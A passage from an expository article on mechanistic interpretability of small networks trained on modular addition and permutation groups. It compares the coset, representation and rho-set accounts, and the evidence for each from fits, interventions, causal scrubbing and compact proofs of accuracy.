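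This happens for every odd p, so we can calculate the largest possible score. The true peak, at x+y, is twice as high as each of the false peaks, at 2x and 2y, so its variance is four times as large. When p is odd, any two of these positions coincide only if x = y, which is true for 1/p of the pairs (x, y). Peaks at unrelated random positions would coincide equally often, so the three peaks are uncorrelated and their variances add in the proportion 4 : 1 : 1. Functions of x+y−j capture all of the true peak's variance and none of the false peaks' variance, so they explain at most 4/6 of the total, or 66.7%.

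This limit follows from the predicted formula, but He and colleagues don't report it. It agrees with the two thirds that plain cosines explain in the idealised network with squaring neurons, but it is more general because it applies to any function of x+y−j. Adding frequencies or changing their weights therefore can't improve the score, even though the predicted formula describes every logit exactly.

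The squaring network turns out to be a close relative of the pizza. Its logits contain the factor cos²(w(a−b)/2) where the pizza has |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, because its neurons square the sum of the inputs where the pizza's take the absolute value. Putting cos² into the formula for r² gives (1/2)²/(3/8) = 2/3 again. The extra factor alone determines how well plain cosines fit:

| Factor in the logits | What the neurons do to the sum of the inputs | Variance explained by plain cosines |
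|---|---|---|
| none | any of the above, with evenly spread phase differences | 100% |
| \|cos(w(a−b)/2)\| | take the absolute value | 81% |
| cos²(w(a−b)/2) | square it | 67% |

The table also gives some reason to doubt how widely the predicted formula applies. In their paper on group composition, He and colleagues give each of the two inputs its own embedding and find that the embeddings' phases are independent and evenly spread. The same averaging as before should then cancel both false peaks, leaving only the peak at the correct answer. The formula therefore seems to apply only when the inputs share an embedding, as they do in the paper on modular addition.

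The test for a pizza would also detect these false peaks. They equal the plain cosines multiplied by cos(w(a−b)), which is nearly what remains of a pizza after fitting the plain cosines. For a network with the predicted logits, adding the pizza terms would raise the score from 67% to about 98%. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, these terms added almost nothing, so false peaks can't explain that paper's low scores of 42% and 57%.

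### Counting cosets

For permutations, the disagreement concerns the same kind of network and much of the same evidence. Stander and colleagues repeated Chughtai and colleagues' setup for S₅ and also trained networks on S₆, the permutations of six objects. They concluded that each neuron detects whether the product ab belongs to a particular coset, and that the networks don't multiply matrices.

The 24 permutations of S₅ that leave object 5 in place form a subgroup. Multiplying all of them by one fixed permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that send 5 to 1. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron that detects this coset. Suppose that b sends 5 to k, and that a sends m to 1. Because b acts first, the product ab sends 5 to 1 exactly when k = m. The neuron adds one amount that depends on a and another that depends on b:

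| Value of m or k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amount for a, by its m | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| amount for b, by its k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is 2(k−m), so it is zero exactly when ab is in the coset. The ReLU also turns negative sums into zeros. If the neuron is active, ab is not in the coset, but if it is inactive, k could be equal to m or smaller. A partner neuron with the opposite signs is active when k is smaller than m. The two activations add up to 2|k−m|, which is zero only when ab is in the coset.

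There are 25 such cosets, one for each combination of an object and a destination, and every permutation belongs to five of them, which together identify it. The network can therefore find the right answer by choosing the candidate c that shares the most cosets with ab.

Sharing a coset means that ab and c send the same object to the same place. The number of objects for which this is true equals the number that abc⁻¹ leaves in place. That number is the trace of a shuffling matrix, which is the standard character plus one. A network that simply counts shared cosets would therefore have the logits

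1 + χ(abc⁻¹)

and the standard character would explain 100% of their variance, although the network never multiplies a matrix. Stander and colleagues prove a broader result. It concerns conjugate subgroups, which differ only by a relabelling of the objects, like the subgroup that fixes 1 and the one that fixes 5. If the Fourier transforms of their cosets concentrate on one irrep, the number of shared cosets correlates with that irrep's character. Stander and colleagues accept that the logits correlate with characters, but they regard this as a result of counting.

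The coset mechanism doesn't always score so highly. An idealised network could have the two neurons described above for each of the 25 cosets, with the logit of c equal to minus their total activity for the five cosets that contain c. The right answer then gets 0, and a candidate one swap away gets between −4 and −16, depending on how far apart the swapped places are in the order from 1 to 5. This order is irrelevant to the task but affects the logits, and no character can describe the difference. The variance of the logits is 30.4, of which the standard character explains 16, or 53%. If the network had more neurons for each coset and they assigned their amounts in different orders, the differences would average out and the score would approach 100%, even though the mechanism and the answers would be the same.

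### Evidence inside the neurons

Chughtai and colleagues had also found the entries of ρ(ab) in the neurons, which looks like more direct evidence of matrix multiplication. We can check what a coset neuron would show in the same test. Because k and m are independent and each takes five equally likely values, the variance of ReLU(2(k−m)) is easy to divide up:

| Part of the neuron's variance | Measured in the standard neurons | Calculated for the coset neuron |
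|---|---|---|
| entries of ρ(a) | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| entries of ρ(b) | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| entries of ρ(ab) | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| everything else | 12.1% | 10.6% |

The agreement is striking, but it isn't strong evidence for cosets, because the breakdown was unlikely to distinguish the two accounts. The idealised ReLU neuron for modular addition has a similar breakdown, and any ReLU applied to the sum of two roughly symmetrical inputs will probably give something close to it.

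To identify cosets, Stander and colleagues looked at what each neuron receives before the ReLU. The input from a alone is a function on the 120 permutations, and so is the input from b. For a function f and a subgroup H, they define the coset concentration as

C = (sum of the variances of f within each coset of H) / (variance of f over the whole group)

C is zero if f is constant on every coset. Because all cosets of H have the same size, the fraction of variance they explain is 1 − C/n, where n is the number of cosets. For a subgroup of 20 permutations with six cosets, one neuron had C = 2.96 after 100,000 training steps, so the cosets explained 51% of the variance. By step 130,000, C was below 10⁻⁵, so they explained more than 99.999%.

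S₅ has 156 subgroups, few enough to try them all on every neuron. The one-element subgroup has to be left out because each of its cosets contains a single permutation, so they would explain any function perfectly. Across 128 networks for S₅ and 100 for S₆, more than 99.2% of the neurons had a coset concentration C below 1 for some subgroup, and most of these were below 10⁻⁶. For a subgroup with five cosets, C = 1 already means that the cosets explain 80% of the variance.

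This fit is much more informative than the fit to the standard irrep, although both can reach 100%. Functions of the standard irrep form a 16-dimensional space, and a typical one takes a different value for nearly every permutation. The inputs to the coset neuron lie in the same space but take only five values, and the representation account gives no obvious reason for so few. The score for this fit helps to choose between mechanisms because it measures something on which the two accounts differ.

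In a second comparison, the output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. The average was −0.2% for neurons whose subgroups were only conjugate, even though these neurons often use the same irrep. Grouping neurons by irrep would therefore put together many that affect the logits in unrelated ways. Irreps and subgroups also don't correspond one to one. For one subgroup of ten permutations, the neurons concentrated on one of two irreps, depending on the training run, but behaved identically in both cases.

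### How far apart the two accounts are

Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks store or multiply the irreps' matrices, except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers. For the sign irrep, the two accounts describe the same neurons. The even and odd permutations are the two cosets of a subgroup, so detecting the coset and multiplying the signs are the same operation.

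They did confirm an important part of the earlier account, since the weights and activations in their networks also concentrate on a few irreps. The theorem of He and colleagues about single-irrep neurons suggests that this tendency is general rather than peculiar to S₅, at least under its assumptions. Chughtai and colleagues were right about which functions the networks use, even if they were wrong about how the networks combine them.

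By the same theorem, each neuron's weights within the irrep end up with the form u·ρ(g)v, where g is the group element and u and v are two fixed lists of numbers. The coset neuron is a special case. If we use the shuffling matrices and let v have a 1 in the fifth position and zeros elsewhere, ρ(g)v depends only on where g sends object 5. The theorem also allows choices of v for which the weights aren't constant on any cosets, so it is compatible with coset neurons but doesn't predict them.

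Even the dispute about multiplication is narrower than it first appears. One entry of the shuffling matrix for ab records whether ab sends 5 to 1, and the 25 cosets correspond to the matrix's 25 entries. A network that detected all 25 cosets perfectly would have calculated the product of two matrices, but by comparing k with m rather than by multiplying and adding entries. Any fit that searches for the entries of ρ(ab) will succeed whichever method the network uses.

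Cosets may also help explain which irreps the networks use. A function that is constant on each of the five cosets of the subgroup that fixes one object is a constant plus a component from the four-dimensional standard irrep. The subgroup with 20 permutations has six cosets, and a function that is constant on each of them is a constant plus a component from a five-dimensional irrep. Multiplying by the sign gives the other irreps of dimension four and five. A matching subgroup for the six-dimensional irrep would need seven cosets, which is impossible because 120 isn't divisible by 7. This would fit the irreps that Chughtai and colleagues observed, which a tendency toward low dimensions doesn't fully explain. But networks could also use smaller subgroups, so this explanation remains a guess.

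Stander and colleagues write that their coset account was still only a theory after they saw the concentration on cosets, and that they became confident in it only after altering the networks to test its specific predictions.

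## What tests go further than a good fit?

A fit describes a network as it is. Researchers can test that description further by changing the network and checking whether the result matches what the description predicts, or by using the description to prove that the network reaches a minimum accuracy. They have tried both on networks that multiply permutations, where there are rival accounts to compare.

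### Altering the permutation networks

In the coset account, a neuron adds a term that depends on a to one that depends on b, and the two cancel when the product ab is in the neuron's coset. Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks trained on S₅. They first removed every neuron with a coset concentration of 1 or more, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the networks. This was a weak test because over 99% of neurons were below that threshold, so they removed only about one neuron per network on average.

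They then made changes for which the coset account predicts particular results:

- Exchanging the embeddings of a and b should ruin the network, because one embedding records right cosets and the other records left cosets.
- Flipping the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons should also ruin it, because the two amounts no longer cancel. Flipping both signs should do no harm.
- Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, because each neuron can then detect its coset without a partner of the opposite sign.
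- Noise with a mean of +1 should do more harm than noise with a mean of −1, because it activates neurons that ought to stay silent.

All of these predictions came true. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on 128 networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the identity alone and the whole group, so the coset account can't apply. The results followed the same pattern:

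| Change | Accuracy, S₅ | Loss, S₅ | Accuracy, modulo 53 | Loss, modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99% | 1.97·10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| exchange the embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| flip both signs | 100% | 1.97·10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| flip one sign | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| absolute value for ReLU | 100% | 3.69·10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| noise with mean +1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
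| noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

(The networks for modulo 53 started with a higher loss because Wu and colleagues trained them for fewer steps.)

Simple algebra explains much of the pattern. In both tasks, the linear halves of the ReLUs largely cancel, so only the absolute-value halves affect the answer. A neuron that receives u from one input and v from the other therefore affects the answer through ½|u+v|, which stays the same when both signs flip. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value doubles this term, and so doubles the margin. Doubling a large margin roughly squares the loss. The square of 1.97·10⁻⁶ is 3.9·10⁻¹², and if about ten wrong candidates are equally close to the right one, the expected loss is a tenth of that, which is almost exactly what Stander and colleagues measured.

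Flipping one sign turns |u+v| into |u−v|. For a neuron that adds two waves, this reverses the sign of the part that depends on a+b. The logits turn upside down, so the right answer gets the lowest score and accuracy falls to 0% rather than to chance level. Exchanging the embeddings sends each one to weights trained for the other, which would break almost any network.

Stander and colleagues point out that the representation account does not predict the improvement from the absolute value. It doesn't predict the opposite either, because it doesn't specify how the neurons multiply matrices. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that networks for modular addition have approximate cosets. If so, the interventions may detect something that both kinds of network share, but they wouldn't be evidence for exact subgroups. Wu and colleagues conclude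 that such interventions can count strongly against an account but only weakly in its favour. That seems right here, because no rival account predicted a different result for any of these interventions.

### Replacing activations systematically

Stander and colleagues took their approach from earlier work on causal abstraction, the idea that an explanation should be a simplified causal model of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory for mechanistic interpretability.

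Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a more automatic method, which turns a hypothesis about a network into a list of replacements that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that a neuron conveys only whether the input is even. Then, when the network runs on 4, one can replace the neuron's activation with its activation on 10. If a neuron is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its activation can come from any input. The method makes all these replacements together and measures how much of the performance remains, where 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels.

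Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to test its hypotheses about a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. The hypotheses preserved between 72% and 88% of the model's performance. The most detailed one scored lowest because it permitted the most replacements. A commenter on Redwood's post reported that the published account of modular addition "held up quite well" under causal scrubbing, but gave no figures.

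Causal scrubbing tests only which inputs a hypothesis treats as equivalent, so it can't distinguish two features that always agree. This seriously limits its use in the dispute over permutations, because the 25 cosets correspond to the 25 entries of the shuffling matrix for ab. A hypothesis about a coset and one about the matching entry would permit the same replacements and get the same score.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

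A compact proof guarantees a lower bound on a model's accuracy with less computation than checking every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) developed the method on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number just below it, and they copy the number they attend to.

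There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them gives its exact accuracy, but requires no understanding. An explanation makes it possible to skip most of the inputs, but anything it doesn't cover must take the value that would do the most harm. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation in which an opponent chooses the replacements. Their results show what each saving costs:

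| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, it checks every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| the division into attention, copying and a direct path | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| also what each of these parts does | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations tended to give better guarantees. The main obstacle was small errors with no recognisable structure. If 128 neurons each have an independent error of size ε, the errors typically add up to about 11ε, but without information about their signs, a proof must allow for 128ε.

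*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they measure the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation together. An intervention does not measure simplicity. An explanation that only listed the network's output for every input would pass any check against those outputs, but it would not shorten the proof.

### The ρ-set circuit

Wu and colleagues applied this method to S₅. To get a useful bound, they needed to know how the neurons work together, which neither the representation account nor the coset account describes in enough detail. They explain it with the ρ-set circuit. For an irrep ρ, a ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that the irrep's matrices only rearrange. The standard irrep of S₅ has a ρ-set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each of the five objects that S₅ permutes. The matrix for a permutation that sends object 1 to place 3 turns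 vector 1 into vector 3.

The network chooses a direction in this space, which gives each vector a height. Suppose that the heights of vectors 1 to 5 are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Each neuron has a pair of labels, i and j. If b sends j to k, and a sends m to i, the neuron computes

ReLU(height of m − height of k)

With i = 1 and j = 5, this is exactly the coset neuron of Stander and colleagues, which is silent when ab sends 5 to 1. The new part of the explanation is how the neurons fit together:

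- All the neurons in a circuit use the same direction, and therefore the same heights.
- The circuit covers all 25 pairs of labels with equal total weight.
- An active neuron lowers the logits of the candidates that send j to i, and raises all the others by a quarter as much.

The right answer therefore wins. When c = ab, every neuron that could lower its logit has m = k and is silent. Adding up the whole circuit gives, apart from a constant and a scale,

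logit of c = −Σ |height of g(l) − height of l|

where g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹ and l runs over the five objects. The logit is minus the total distance by which g moves the heights. If c is right, g is the identity and the distance is zero. Any other g moves at least two objects, so the logit is lower as long as no two heights are equal. The logits depend on a, b and c only through g, so the margin is the same for every pair of inputs.

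For a single neuron's input weights, this explanation is equivalent to the two older observations combined. Wu and colleagues prove that a function on the group comes from a ρ-set exactly when it belongs to one irrep and is constant on the cosets of some subgroup. The older accounts were both right about individual neurons, but their descriptions of how neurons relate to each other were incomplete.

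A perfect ρ-set circuit would also score only modestly on a character fit. With evenly spaced heights, its logits are the same as those in the earlier coset example, and the standard character explains 53% of their variance. A calculation shows that no choice of five heights raises this above about 57%, because five points on a line can't all be equally far apart. In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the standard character explains 79% of the variance left after removing the sign, so that network must depart from the simplest version of the circuit, perhaps by combining several sets of heights.

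Wu and colleagues also use circuit size to explain why networks learn some irreps more often than others. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard irrep and ten for the standard irrep times the sign, so the complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively. The two five-dimensional irreps need 36 and 144. The six-dimensional irrep would need 400, and the networks of Chughtai and colleagues never used it. But those networks used the two five-dimensional irreps about equally often, even though one needs four times as many neurons as the other, so circuit size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

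### From the circuit to a guaranteed accuracy

The proof for a trained network has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network. Label each neuron with an irrep, a pair of vectors and a scale, and replace its weights with the ones that the ρ-set circuit prescribes.
2. Find the idealised network's margin. Because the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs, it is enough to run one pair.
3. For each pair, find an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can depart from the idealised ones in favour of a wrong answer. The limit uses the sizes of the differences between the two sets of weights, and assumes that these differences combine in the most harmful way.
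4. Count the pairs for which the margin from step 2 is larger than the limit from step 3.

Suppose the idealised margin is 10. If the departures on one pair can favour a wrong answer by at most 7, the real network must answer that pair correctly. If the limit for another pair is 12, the guarantee doesn't cover it, although the network may well get it right.

A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because its idealised network would be far from the real one and the limit in step 3 would exceed the margin. The method saves time mostly by not calculating 120 logits for every pair.

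Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and compared the guarantees:

| Basis of the proof | Networks | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| checking every pair | 100 | 100% |
| ρ-sets | 100 | 50.4% |
| ρ-sets, only networks without known deviations | 55 | 91.7% |
| cosets | 100 | 0% |

The ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. The 0.75 seconds excludes the search for the explanation, which Wu and colleagues repeated several times for each network, keeping the labels that gave the best bound. The time saved matters only as evidence that the explanation compresses what the network does.

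The ρ-set bound averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found two common deviations. In some networks, the neurons did not all use the same direction. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, so they may have settled on a worse solution. In others, some of the pairs of vectors were missing. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the complete sum from a sample of its terms.

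All 100 networks had neurons that belonged to single irreps and were constant on cosets. All would have counted as successes by the standards of the two older accounts, yet Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half. They discovered the gap because an attempted proof failed. 50.4% is a fairer summary of their account than 91.7%, since the higher figure leaves out networks that violate the account's assumptions. The share of networks with such violations was similar for the permutations of four objects, at 48%, but rose to 78% for the even permutations of five objects.

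### What a bound of zero means

The 0% for cosets does not refute the coset account. Checking every pair confirms that the networks answer correctly, so the zero reflects only what this proof could derive from that account. The account does not specify the amount a neuron assigns to each coset and specifies little about the output weights, so the proof had to assume the worst case for both. Its idealised networks had positive margins, but the possible departures from those networks were much larger than the margins.

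Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, because there is no formal rule for translating an explanation into a proof. They also failed to find useful bounds on the loss, even when they adapted the proofs that had worked for accuracy. Therefore, although a high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, a bound of zero is only a reason to look for what is missing.

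The FVE has the opposite weakness. It averages the errors, so a high FVE guarantees almost nothing about individual answers. In an adder with p = 113 and five equally strong key frequencies, the highest wrong logit is about 1.5 standard deviations below the right one. A residual can reverse their order by lowering the right logit and raising the wrong one by slightly more than 0.75 standard deviations each. The squares of these two changes add up to about 1.13, compared with 113 for the whole row of logits. A residual with about 1% of the variance could therefore make every answer wrong while the five cosines still explained about 99%. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied makes no mistakes, although its residual has five times that share of the variance.

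### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Proofs have also revealed something new about modular addition. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied transformers with constant attention and p = 59, the same setting in which Zhong and colleagues had found the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had checked what the neurons compute by running them on every input, but Yip and colleagues wanted an explanation that would predict the result from the weights.

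Each neuron responds to a wave with some phase φ, and its output weights form a wave with phase 2φ. He and colleagues later found the same doubling in their networks. The phases at each frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each neuron is one rectangle. Its activation times its output wave gives the height, and the size of its weights gives the width. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with an exact value:

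∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs once around the circle. This is how neurons that can only add their inputs produce a wave in a+b−c. (The pizza's extra factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, multiplies the whole sum.)

To prove that a real network comes close to the integral, Yip and colleagues used the fact that the relevant curve is never steeper than 2. Within one rectangle, the curve therefore stays close to its value at the neuron's phase, so the gaps between the phases limit the total error. The calculation covers all values of a, b and c together and takes time proportional to the number of neurons.

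For the four key frequencies of their main network, the proven upper bound on the error was 48% to 70% of the average size of the integral. The actual error, which they measured by trying every input, was only 3% to 5%. Most of the difference arises because some stretches of the curve have too many rectangles and others too few, and these errors partly cancel in ways the proof can't account for. The bound applies to the sum over neurons at each frequency, not to the network's accuracy, so it isn't comparable with the percentages for S₅.

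Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. These 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total, and the actual error was below 10% for 295 of them. For those 295, the median guaranteed error was 40%, compared with 85% for a crude bound that doesn't use the integral.

The explanation also accounts for why plain cosines fit the main network's logits better than the pizza formula did, even though the network had constant attention. Plain cosines explained 98% of the variance, and the pizza formula explained 86%. When Yip and colleagues kept only the absolute-value half of each ReLU, the scores reversed, to 85% for plain cosines and 99% for the pizza formula. The difference comes from the accompanying pizzas, which had little influence in the network of Zhong and colleagues but were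 strong enough in the main network to make a pizza's logits look almost exactly like a clock's.
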